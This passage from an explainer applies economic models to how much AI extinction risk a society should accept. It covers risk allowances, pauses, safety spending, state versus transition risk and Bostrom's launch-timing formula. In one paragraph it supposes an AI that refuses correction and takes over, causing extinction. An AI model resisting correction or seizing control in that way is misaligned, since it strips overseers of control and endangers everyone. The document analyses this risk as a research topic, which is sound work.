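| γ = 2, 24-year pause | 7.4 | 0.7% |

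Time preference matters more here than γ does. If ρ is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the best pause shrinks to about three years, because impatient people mind the postponed growth more than they value the lower risk.

A society with a fixed risk allowance has more reason to wait than the one Houlden considers, which can take as much risk as it likes. At the starting hazard, a 1 percent allowance permits one year of AI, which makes people 35 percent richer. After a 24-year pause, the same allowance permits eleven years, which multiplies consumption by 28. But this assumes that safety work keeps succeeding at the same rate throughout the pause. Houlden warns that a pause on its own is unlikely to make AI safer, and without progress on safety, waiting would be a pure loss.

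### A calculation that allows almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a far more cautious conclusion from what looks like the same model (p(doom) is the probability that AI destroys humanity). They assume that very fast growth requires people to hand the main decisions over to AI, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. After that handover, growth rises from 1.75 percent a year to between 5 and 40 percent, unless the AI's goals conflict with human survival.

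In their preferred case, with growth of 30 percent, ρ at 3 percent and γ at 1.5, the largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28 percent. (The paper misprints this once as 0.0028 percent.) At γ = 2, the limit falls to about 1 in 87,000. They conclude that society should not build such AI unless it is almost completely safe.

Most of the gap between these results and Jones's comes from how the two models value being alive. Both give death a wellbeing of zero. Jones chose ū to match the value that Americans put on a life-year. Growiec and Prettner instead gave zero wellbeing to a person consuming the bare minimum needed to survive, and measured everyone else's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. The cutoffs they report fit present consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, which would make the minimum about one dollar a year if people today consume 47,000 dollars a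 year.

That choice matters enormously once γ is above 1. The table compares their cutoffs with those from the same growth rates and ρ if a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption.

| γ | Implied value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Their cutoff | Cutoff if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | about 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | about 47,000 | 0.0012% | 8% |

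Someone who valued a life-year at 47,000 years of consumption would give up almost anything to avoid a tiny risk of dying, but people accept such risks whenever they cross a road. The last column is more believable. It still shows the accepted risk falling steeply as γ rises, but it doesn't support the claim that any γ above 1 rules out all but the safest AI.

In another of their scenarios, extinction is certain but comes only after a delay. With γ at 1.5, they find AI worth building if the delay is at least 196 years. If a life-year is worth 6, the minimum delay falls to 63 years.

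They also consider an AI whose goals suit people at first, but which refuses correction when those goals turn out to be wrong and causes extinction 50 years after it takes over. They would accept a 1.2 percent chance of that, more than four times the chance they would accept of immediate extinction. Discounting the loss at 3 percent a year for 50 years accounts for nearly all of the difference. A cap on the probability of extinction would treat the two risks equally, even though the delayed extinction would leave people 50 more years of life and growth.

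### Is extinction worse than everyone dying?

Jones models extinction as the sum of individual deaths. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces a 10 percent risk in either case. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

There are good reasons for this feeling. After a disaster that killed one person in ten, the survivors could mourn, rebuild and have children, and what people had made and learned would still matter to somebody. Growiec and Prettner make a related point about evolution: when parents face separate risks, some can die and others can still leave descendants, but a risk that strikes everyone together could leave no descendants at all. The 10-million-dollar value of a life is based on separate risks. It reflects what people will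 pay for their own safety and doesn't include the value of humanity's survival.

A modest extra weight on extinction changes the result. If extinction is *k* times as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the stopping rule becomes *k* × *v*(*c*) = *g*/δ. With 10 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent, people should never start using AI if *k* is above 1.67, even with γ at 1. So the 33 percent risk in the first table depends as much on treating extinction as ordinary death as on γ.

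*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a forum post by harsimony (2024), tries to build the objection into the mathematics by making society averse to risk in the size of the population, as individuals are to risk in their consumption. In its example, AI brings infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. A society that values people in proportion to their number would accept a 52 percent chance of extinction for this. If value rises only with the logarithm of population, the figure is 36 percent, and with a more sharply curved function it is 8 percent. The last figure is fragile, because at today's population that function is so flat that the rate of population growth hardly affects the answer. But the range shows that curvature in the value of population can matter as much as curvature in the value of consumption.

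### A ceiling that may move

The other serious doubt is about the ceiling on wellbeing, which largely determines how much risk is acceptable when γ is 1.5 or 2. The formula assumes that growth means more of the same sort of consumption. But a medieval king with unlimited gold could not buy a flight or a recording of his favourite song, and much of the growth since then has come from goods that did not exist in his time. If AI brings new goods on that scale, the ceiling might rise.

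With γ at 2, today's wellbeing is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite consumption is worth an immediate extinction risk of at most 14 percent, even if the economy would never grow without AI. If new goods lifted the ceiling to 10, the maximum would be 40 percent. The possibility of such goods weakens both the case for caution and the claim that later doublings of income hardly matter. Estimates of γ from taxes, working hours or happiness surveys cannot settle whether new goods would lift the ceiling, because they all compare people who choose from roughly the same set of goods.

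In these models, γ describes attitudes to risk, timing and inequality, and it also determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner caution that one value may not suit both uses. They add that the actual decision may be made by a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk. Those people might well act as if γ were 1 or less, while most of the public would choose a higher value.

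Each of these cutoffs applies to a single gamble, and harsimony asks what happens to a society that uses such a cutoff at several turning points. The risks accumulate as they do when an allowance refills, but much faster. With γ at 1.5, the cutoff is 10 percent, and five gambles at that cutoff carry a 41 percent chance of extinction.

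## Should a society accept less risk as it grows richer?

In the models above, people gamble once, or run AI for some years and then stop. In other models, a society keeps getting richer and can pay for safety. How much risk it should accept each year again depends on whether γ is above 1.

### Russian roulette

Jones built an early model of this kind in *Life and Growth* (2016). In the model, researchers run an experiment every year that permanently raises everyone's consumption but has a small, fixed chance of killing everyone. Society can end the risk at any time by stopping the experiments. Economists call this the Russian roulette model.

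People should stop experimenting once *v*(*c*), the value of a life-year, reaches the ratio of growth to risk, a rule Jones later applied to AI. Suppose each year's experiment raises consumption by 2 percent and carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The ratio is then 20, while today a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption. With γ at 2, people should stop after 55 years, when they are three times as rich, at a total risk of 5 percent. With γ at 1.5, they should stop after 101 years, at a total risk of 10 percent. With γ at 1, they should continue for 700 years, at a total risk of 50 percent. If γ is below 1, they should never stop, as in the AI model.

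Jones also had a fuller model, in which inventors choose between conventional technology and safety technology. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), growth does no harm in that model. But safety becomes worth more than growth as people get richer, and the two compete for the same inventors.

### When a society starts paying for safety

A society that stops all experiments gives up all further growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let people give up part of their consumption instead. The level of technology, *A*, sets the most that people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate *g*. People consume a share *x* of that maximum and give up the rest to reduce risk, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

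$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\, A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale, α measures how fast better technology raises the danger and β (which has a new meaning here) measures how well sacrifices reduce it. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if people keep consuming everything they can. Giving up a tenth of consumption cuts the hazard by 19 percent.

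The model requires β to be larger than α. A society whose technology has doubled can then keep its consumption constant, put all the gains into safety, and lower the hazard (by half, in the example). If β were smaller than α, even putting all the gains into safety would not be enough, and the only possible outcomes would be catastrophe or consumption falling towards zero.

To find the best *x*, compare what people gain and lose by consuming 1 percent more. The gain in wellbeing is proportional to *c* × *c*^(−γ), or *c*^(1−γ). The hazard rises by β percent, and the loss is that rise multiplied by the value of the future, *V*. On the best path the two are equal:

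$$c^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,V$$

In a poor society with little technology, the left side is larger even when people consume everything they can, because marginal utility is high, the hazard is low, and the future is worth less when people in it will also be fairly poor. Such a society should spend nothing on safety, and its hazard rises at αg a year. As technology improves, the gain from extra consumption shrinks while the hazard and the value of the future grow, until the two sides are equal at some date *t\**. From then on, people give up a growing share of their potential consumption, and if γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls towards zero.

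A Kuznets curve rises and then falls as incomes grow, and some economists have found this shape in pollution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the idea to extinction risk. "Safety is a luxury", they write, so a society can become rich enough to destroy itself before it is rich enough to pay for protection. The curve appears at any positive rate of time preference, so their result doesn't require people to care much about the distant future.

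### Why survival depends on γ being above 1

Rearranging the last equation gives the hazard that a society should accept after *t\**:

$$\delta = \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{\beta V}$$

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so *V* has one too. The numerator keeps shrinking as consumption grows, and the hazard falls exponentially. The total hazard over all time is therefore finite, as with the shrinking risks in Ord's example, so humanity may never suffer a catastrophe.

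When γ is exactly 1, the numerator stays constant and *V* grows linearly, so the hazard falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow to keep the chance of long-run survival above zero. With the growth rate, time preference, α and β from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard approaches 1/*t*, and the chance of surviving falls by about 90% every time *t* increases tenfold.

When γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the gain from extra consumption. The hazard then settles at a constant level, which is 0.5 percent a year when γ is 0.5 and the other values are unchanged. Humanity would last about 200 more years on average, because people would keep finding extra consumption worth the danger.

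The Russian roulette model has almost the same boundary, except that survival is possible when γ is exactly 1, because a society that stops experimenting faces no risk.

### Thirty-five percent

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated the path with γ at 1.5, ρ at 2 percent and growth at 2 percent. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is the present. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. In their simulation, the chance of surviving forever from now is about 65 percent.

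With these numbers, the hazard peaks just below 0.18 percent a year around year 100, and the chance of catastrophe before then is about 3.4 percent. The rest of the 35 percent risk comes later, because the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 170 years. Safety also reduces consumption, which ends up growing 0.8 percent a year instead of 2. A century after the peak, people consume less than a third of what they could.

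Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the constants so that the hazard would start falling around year 100, so the date of the peak is not a finding. They also acknowledge an unappealing feature of the model, that people make no sacrifices for safety while the hazard rises. Changing the hazard function where sacrifices are small would fix this without altering the model's long-run behavior.

A society on this path would use up a 1 percent allowance in under nine years, though the simulated hazard covers all human-made dangers, not only AI. The simulated planner would choose to exceed the allowance because nothing in the calculation limits risk to 1 percent.

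### State risk and transition risk

The simulation assumes state risk, which is danger from the technology people have at a given time. A nuclear arsenal poses state risk because every year it exists brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, as when a laboratory trains a model whose behaviour nobody can predict. Gan, who models both, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

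If all risk is state risk, moving faster through a dangerous stage lowers the total risk, because people spend fewer years in it. In the simulation, leaping forward ten years today raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, even though the yearly risk is higher then. If development stopped, any constant yearly risk would eventually make catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower there, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repeats one of them would end in catastrophe.

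Speed may not affect total transition risk. If the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on when it happens, running ten experiments in one year carries the same total risk as running them over ten years, and only cancelling some of them reduces it. Going faster does raise the total if experiments are more dangerous when they happen close together.

In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner stressed that a general acceleration usually lowers total risk or leaves it unchanged. In their revision, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they instead looked for the growth rate that minimizes total risk, and concluded that it is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk. The best rate can be finite because, when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, faster growth cuts state risk but adds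 transition risk, according to passages from the revision reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

Suppose the yearly transition hazard rises with the square of speed. Doubling the speed then halves the state risk, because covering the same ground takes half as long, but doubles the transition risk. The total is smallest at the speed where the two risks are equal. If transition risk is four times state risk at today's speed, the safest speed is half of today's, and slowing to it cuts the total by a fifth. If state risk is instead four times transition risk, the safest speed is double today's.

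The answer for AI therefore depends on a ratio that nobody has measured. In Gan's model, the danger of building a stronger AI depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. That is why slowing the company down throughout raised the total risk when safety research was useless. But if safety methods improve at their own pace, however fast AI improves, speeding up AI alone raises the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and a large enough acceleration of everything else reduces a good chance of survival to zero.

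Spending on safety can also change how speed affects transition risk. Once a society is making sacrifices for safety, faster progress leads it to sacrifice more, and in the 2024 model this can outweigh the added danger. With γ at 1.5 and β at 2, going faster for a short time lowers total transition risk as long as the hazard rises more slowly than the fifth power of speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this result depends heavily on the assumption that a single safety effort protects against every experiment under way. That is true of monitoring sewage for new viruses, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

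The distinction between transition risk and yearly risk changes how a delay affects a fixed allowance. Suppose a new model brings 0.2 percentage points of transition risk and then 0.02 points for each year it runs. Releasing it now uses 0.6 points of a twenty-year allowance, while releasing it in fifteen years uses only 0.3. Waiting reduces the total risk if something safer will replace the model on a fixed date, but not if the model will run for just as long after a later start. Waiting also uses up the allowance if the new model would replace older systems that carry 0.03 points of risk a year. Fifteen years of delay would then use 0.45 points without any added benefit.

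### Is the danger really temporary?

The Kuznets curve matters to philosophers because it would explain why humanity might be living through a short, unusually dangerous period, often called the time of perils. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we are in one. According to *Summary* (Harris 2023), he argues that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important only if the danger drops below about 1 percent a century within fifty centuries, and that nobody has shown it will. He considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for such a drop but has three objections. First, in the 2020 draft he criticised, danger comes from consumption, but the worst risks seem to come from technology. Second, more work on safety may not be enough to contain those risks. Third, real societies may not behave as well as the model's planner.

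The 2024 model avoids the first objection because its hazard rises directly with technology. It would also fit Thorstad's timetable, since with the simulation's numbers the hazard drops below 1 percent a century about six or seven centuries after its peak.

The second objection still stands, because the condition that β exceeds α simply assumes that sacrifices can outpace the danger. Nobody has evidence about either number over centuries, and the next invention could change both. In an early solo draft, Aschenbrenner allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and safety research had steeply diminishing returns.

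The third is the most damaging. A single planner choosing risks for the whole world would have no nuclear arsenals. Countries build them because they fear each other, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. AI companies and governments face a similar problem if each expects a rival to go ahead. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the danger depends on market structure, scarce resources and institutions as well as on technology. Growiec and Prettner add that if powerful AI starts acting on fixed goals before people recognise a growing danger, people may be unable to respond, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

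A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the first draft, pointed out that the draft's curves run for centuries, while people who worry about AI usually have the next 20 to 100 years in mind. Over the first hundred years of one of those curves, faster growth appeared to raise the risk of extinction. An allowance for the next twenty years covers a period when the curve is still rising, so it can't rely much on wealth eventually bringing safety.

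The point behind Jones's stopping rule still holds despite these objections. If γ is above 1, richer people should be willing to give up a larger share of their consumption to avoid the same risk, whether or not governments act on that willingness.

### What a safe year is worth

Suppose now that a society with a fixed allowance also counts what a catastrophe would destroy. A unit of risk spent at date *t* brings *b* in consumption and costs a chance of losing *V*, so judged from today it is worth

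$$e^{-\rho t}\left[\,b(t)\,c(t)^{-\gamma} - V(t)\,\right]$$

Postponing the unit by a year doesn't protect the distant future, because the society takes the risk anyway and a catastrophe in either year would destroy everything that came after. It protects only the year in between. During that year nobody runs the risk, and everyone gets a year of life whose value is *v*(*c*). Working out how the expression changes with time, and dividing by *c* × *c*^(−γ), gives the revised condition. Saving pays when

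$$(\rho + \gamma g_c - g_b)\,\frac{b}{c} \;<\; v(c)$$

If benefits grow faster than ρ + γg_c, the left side is negative and the society does better to save its allowance, as before. If they grow more slowly, waiting causes a loss, but it may still be right if that loss is smaller than the value of the safe year. The benefit per unit of probability is *b*, where a whole unit means certain catastrophe, so *b*/*c* is the benefit of a whole unit measured in years of consumption.

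If γ is 2, ρ is 1 percent, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption, then the future is worth about 667 years of today's consumption. A unit of risk is worth taking only if its benefit is at least that large. The safe year is worth 6 of those 667 years, or 0.9 percent. For a unit that only just meets the threshold, the growth in *b* needed to justify waiting therefore drops from 5 percent a year to about 4.1 percent. For a unit with ten times that benefit, it drops only to 4.9 percent, because the safe year is small beside the benefit the society would postpone.

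The table shows the growth needed for a unit that only just repays its cost.

| Consumption growth | γ | Cost of a unit of risk, in years of consumption | Growth in *b* needed, basic condition | With the safe year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 800 | 3% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 1.5 | 700 | 4% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 2 | 667 | 5% | 4.1% |
| 8% | 1 | 1,400 | 9% | 8.6% |
| 8% | 1.5 | 760 | 13% | 12.2% |
| 8% | 2 | 689 | 17% | 16.1% |

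If *b* grows 6 percent a year, the middle estimate, saving is better than spending in the first three rows and worse in the last three, with or without the correction. The safe year matters when the decision is close. With consumption growing 4 percent a year, the safe year raises the break-even elasticity from 1.25 to about 1.45.

For a unit worth taking, the correction is at most ρ. As long as people are getting richer, every later year is worth at least as much as this one, so *V* is at least this year's wellbeing divided by ρ, and this year's wellbeing is at most a share ρ of *V*. The safe year therefore cancels most of the time preference. With ρ at 3 percent instead of 1, the basic condition in the example requires 7 percent growth, but the corrected one requires 4.2 percent, hardly more than before. So for units that are barely worth their risk, falling marginal utility still matters,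 but impatience, which seemed to favour spending the allowance early, has almost no effect.

In the earlier examples, a tenth of a percentage point of risk yields a gain of 100 dollars, but taking that risk is as bad as losing two thirds of a year's consumption, or about 27,000 dollars per person. Even if the gain were permanent, it would be worth only about 3,300 dollars. A society that counted the loss would refuse the risk today, even if its allowance permitted it. If the benefit grew 10 percent a year, a permanent gain of this kind would take about 35 years to become worth the risk. The examples therefore describe the timing of an allowance correctly only if somebody has already decided that the risk is acceptable.

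### Should the allowance itself shrink?

The same arithmetic gives the hazard a society should accept in each year. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equation, the best hazard after *t\** is 1 divided by β times the cost of a unit in years of consumption. With β at 2 and a cost of 667 years, that is 0.075 percent a year. The cost rises as people get richer, so the hazard falls. The table adds up the risk worth taking in different periods if consumption grows 2 percent a year and ρ is 1 percent. (It leaves out the small effect of the risk itself on the value of the future.)

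| Period | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 20 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Years 21 to 40 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Years 81 to 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| All future years | certain catastrophe | 6.5% | 3.6% |

Over the first twenty years γ makes almost no difference, and the result is close to a 1 percent allowance. This is a coincidence, since doubling β to 4 would halve every figure in the first row. γ matters more in later periods. With γ at 1.5 or 2, survivors may set a new, smaller allowance every twenty years, and the total never passes a fixed limit. This is a better answer to whether the budget should refill than a flat refusal, because people in year 21 have their own reason to accept less risk.

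Faster growth makes the allowance shrink sooner. If consumption grows 8 percent a year and γ is 2, the society should accept a catastrophic risk of about 0.7 percent in the first twenty years, 0.14 percent in the next twenty, and 0.9 percent over all time.

These figures assume that a given sacrifice always cuts the hazard by the same proportion, so at a constant hazard the benefit of risk grows only as fast as the economy. If AI's benefit per unit of risk grows faster than the cost of a unit, the society should accept more risk later, even though its greater wealth raises that cost. The cost grows about 4.1 percent a year when γ is 2 and consumption grows at 2 percent.

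A richer society can also keep taking the same steps and pay to make each one safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth 100,000 dollars per person, or about 5 percent of GDP a year if the danger falls within the next two decades. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even if people place no value on future generations. The right amount depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows.

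Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk entirely would have been worth $30,000 to each person, and the country gave up around $3,000 per person. The comparison suggests that the public will accept large costs to avoid a risk of death, but it doesn't show that people would give up as much as the formula allows.

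Jones's figure of 5 percent would rise with wealth. If people were twice as rich, the same 1 percent risk would justify spending about 11 percent of GDP a year with γ at 2, and 5.6 percent with γ at 1. Under a fixed allowance, spending on safety raises *b*, because a step that is half as dangerous uses half as much of the allowance. A society therefore has a reason to save some of its allowance if it expects its richer successors to spend heavily on safety.

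### When people expect extinction anyway

A larger danger does not always make people more careful. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares two reasons for discounting the future, one's own death and human extinction. To a completely selfish person they are the same, since either ends their consumption. For people who care about their descendants, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. With a constant population and no other reason for impatience, a family's discount rate therefore equals the risk of extinction.

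When people think extinction is more likely, they become more impatient and place less value on investments that pay off in the distant future. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

A higher risk of extinction from other causes can greatly increase the AI risk worth accepting. Suppose people come to expect a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from causes unrelated to AI, which raises ρ from 1 to 2 percent. In the example with γ at 2, the cost of a unit of AI risk falls from 667 years of consumption to 325, so the hazard worth accepting from AI doubles. The best time to take that risk hardly changes, because the growth in *b* needed to justify waiting stays between 4.1 and 4.2 percent for a unit of risk whose benefits only just cover its cost.

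The paradox is weaker when people can reduce the danger itself. Take a society with constant consumption, where a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption and the discount rate ρ is 1 percent before any extinction risk. Permanently cutting the hazard by 0.1 percentage points is worth about 50 years of consumption if the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, but only about 7 if it starts at 2 percent. Growiec and Prettner describe this effect. Halving the hazard, however, is worth more when the hazard starts higher, about 26 years of consumption at 0.1 percent and 100 years at 2 percent. Which comparison is right depends on whether safety work removes a fixed amount of risk or a fixed share. Research that improves every model probably removes a share.

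Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their argument. If people believe that an intervention will succeed, they can lower their estimate of the extinction risk when they approve it, which restores their patience. Their examples are a pause in dangerous AI development and investment in safety research. The exception is broad, since hardly anyone would support a pause or pay for research that they expected to fail. Growiec and Prettner's result better describes people who accept that the danger is real but doubt that anything can be done about it.

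## What if AI's benefit is longer lives rather than more goods?

In the examples so far, society takes risk in return for extra consumption, whose marginal utility falls as people grow richer. AI might also prevent early deaths, and a year of life does not lose value in the same way. An extra year brings all the wellbeing of that year, *u*(*c*), which rises with income because a richer person lives more comfortably.

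The table compares the two benefits, using the utility function Jones fitted to the value of a life-year. Each figure is a percentage of the same benefit's value today.

| Times as rich | Extra $100, γ = 1.5 | Extra life-year, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 112% | 110% | 108% |
| 10 | 3% | 138% | 123% | 115% |
| 55 | 0.25% | 167% | 129% | 116% |

The amount people would pay for a year of life rises faster than their income. If γ is 2, doubling a person's consumption raises the amount they would pay for a year of life from $240,000 to more than $1 million.

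### The timing condition for lives

Let ℓ(*t*) be the extra life-years per person that a unit of risk buys at date *t*, and let g_ℓ be its growth rate. Judged from today, the unit is worth e^(−ρ*t*) ℓ(*t*) *u*(*c*(*t*)), so its value changes each year at the rate

$$g_\ell + \frac{g_c}{v(c)} - \rho$$

The middle term is the growth of *u*(*c*). A 1 percent rise in consumption raises *u*(*c*) by 1/*v*(*c*) percent, so when a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption, 2 percent growth adds a third of a percentage point. The term γg_c, which made waiting unattractive when consumption grew fast, no longer appears. γ still affects how quickly *v*(*c*) rises, but this has little effect.

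For example, suppose a unit of the allowance spent today gives each person about three hours and forty minutes of extra life, worth 100 dollars. The table shows the unit's value after a fifteen-year wait, in today's dollars, with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1.5.

| Benefit per unit of risk grows | Consumption grows | If the benefit is goods | If the benefit is lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 2% a year | $246 | $404 |
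| 10% a year | 8% a year | $64 | $444 |
| 2% a year | 2% a year | $74 | $122 |

Waiting is better in every row when the benefit is longer life. In the middle row, waiting becomes better even if only a tenth of today's benefit comes as extra life and the rest as goods. The saved unit would then be worth about 102 dollars, compared with 100 now.

This assumes that lives saved per unit of risk grow as fast as goods do, and there is no data on that either. The middle estimate of 6 percent for g_b included 2 points for economic growth, which raises the dollar value of a discovery but not the number of people a cure saves. Without those 2 points, the estimate is about 4 percent. If a cure would save the same number of people at any date, g_ℓ is zero, and the society should release it now unless consumption is growing very fast.

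Counting the safe year that people gain by waiting further reduces the growth in lives saved needed to justify the delay. For a unit of risk whose benefit only just outweighs its harm, the value of that year cancels the whole of ρ, so any growth in the lives saved is enough to justify waiting.

### Other benefits that stay scarce

Life-years are an extreme case of a change in relative prices that environmental economists had already noticed. Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner argued in 2007 that a single discount rate for all benefits is wrong if some goods become plentiful and others don't. If people have ten times as many clothes but the same number of forests, each forest is worth more clothes than before.

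Suppose ordinary consumption grows at g_c while the amount of the scarce good stays fixed, and let σ now be the elasticity of substitution between them. The price of the scarce good, measured in ordinary goods, then rises at g_c/σ a year. As long as the scarce good provides only a small part of people's wellbeing, one more unit of it changes in value at

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \gamma\right) g_c$$

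With γ at 1.5 and σ at 0.5, the scarce good gains value at 1 percent a year when consumption grows 2 percent, and at 4 percent when consumption grows 8 percent. With σ at 1, it loses value at the same rates. The result depends on how well more ordinary goods can make up for the scarce one, which is hard to measure. In 2008, Sterner and Martin Persson added rising relative prices to a standard climate-economy model and found that they could justify emission cuts as deep as those Nicholas Stern had defended with a very low discount rate.

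Cheaper software, entertainment, transport and manufactured goods would lose value as people grow richer, while cures, pain relief, protection against pandemics and the survival of other species would mostly keep their value. Some benefits fall partly into both groups. For example, a cheaper way to make an existing drug saves money for people who already take it and saves lives among people who could not afford it.

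Health spending is some evidence that additional years of life stay valuable as people get richer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who argued that richer societies spend a larger share of GDP on health because further consumption adds little while further years of life still add a lot.

### When AI halves the death rate

The cutoffs of 4.9 percent at γ = 2 and 1.9 percent at γ = 3 assume that AI raises only consumption. Jones also considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The cutoffs then rise to 29.0 percent at γ = 2 and 26.5 percent at γ = 3. The rows for 1.25 and 1.5 and the middle column show results from his formula for cases he does not report.

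| γ | 10% growth only | Halved death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 17% | 27% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

The middle column barely changes with γ. Halving deaths cuts the model's discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of wellbeing worth a third more. For that gain, people should accept up to a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, regardless of how much they value extra consumption.

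Jones explains that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units". A person who faces a 0.5 percent chance of extinction each year and a 0.5 percent chance of dying from other causes is as likely to survive as one who faces no extinction risk and a 1 percent chance of dying. Consumption can offset a risk of death only through the utility it adds, which has a ceiling.

Greater patience lowers the cutoff when AI only makes people richer, but raises it when AI also lengthens their lives. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, and γ is 2. If the discount rate without AI falls from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. The discount rate with AI is then only 0.05 percent, which makes a future of steady wellbeing worth eleven times as much as it would be without AI, so even a very high risk looks worth taking.

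A result that extreme should make people suspicious of the model, especially its assumption about births. Jones holds births per person fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. To show that this doesn't drive the result, he considers a world where the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives a fixed number of years and nobody discounts the future. In that world, doubling the lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange.

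That check removes the endless growth but keeps the larger population. Suppose instead that people had fewer children as lives grew longer, so that the population at every date was the same as without AI. Longer lives would then add nothing to the total wellbeing of everyone alive, and the cutoff at γ = 2 would return to 4.9 percent. Yet anybody offered another hundred healthy years would call it a gain. Counting that gain requires asking what it is worth to particular people.

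### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom considers only people who are now alive. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will die within decades.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would end ageing and hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries. That gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching lengthens the average life when

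$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any *x* below 97 percent.

The 1,400-year figure is a result of arithmetic, not a medical forecast. Bostrom repeated it on a podcast in November 2026 and called it perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound", but he has offered no clinical evidence that such lives are possible, according to International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*. Judging by the review described in NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years*, research on ageing is still at the stage of resetting cells and testing drugs that clear out worn ones. But the argument doesn't depend on lives that long, since the cutoff would still be 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life.

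### How long to wait

A launch need not happen today or never. Bostrom supposes that safety work lowers the risk by a constant share each year, while people go on dying at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 2.5 percent, the rate that gives 40 years of remaining life. After a successful launch, they die at the much lower rate *m*₁. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$p^{*} = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

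where *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. Waiting costs the long lives of those who die in the meantime, and it gains a better chance for those who survive. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, *p\** is 19 percent. His formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
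| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Intermediate rates of safety progress favour long delays. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress makes the wait short.

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The first is a 3 percent yearly discount on later life-years, which lengthens the delay because the centuries after a launch then count for much less than the next few decades. The second is a better quality of life after a launch. If life then is twice as good as it is now, people lose more by waiting. The third is a diminishing value of extra years, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

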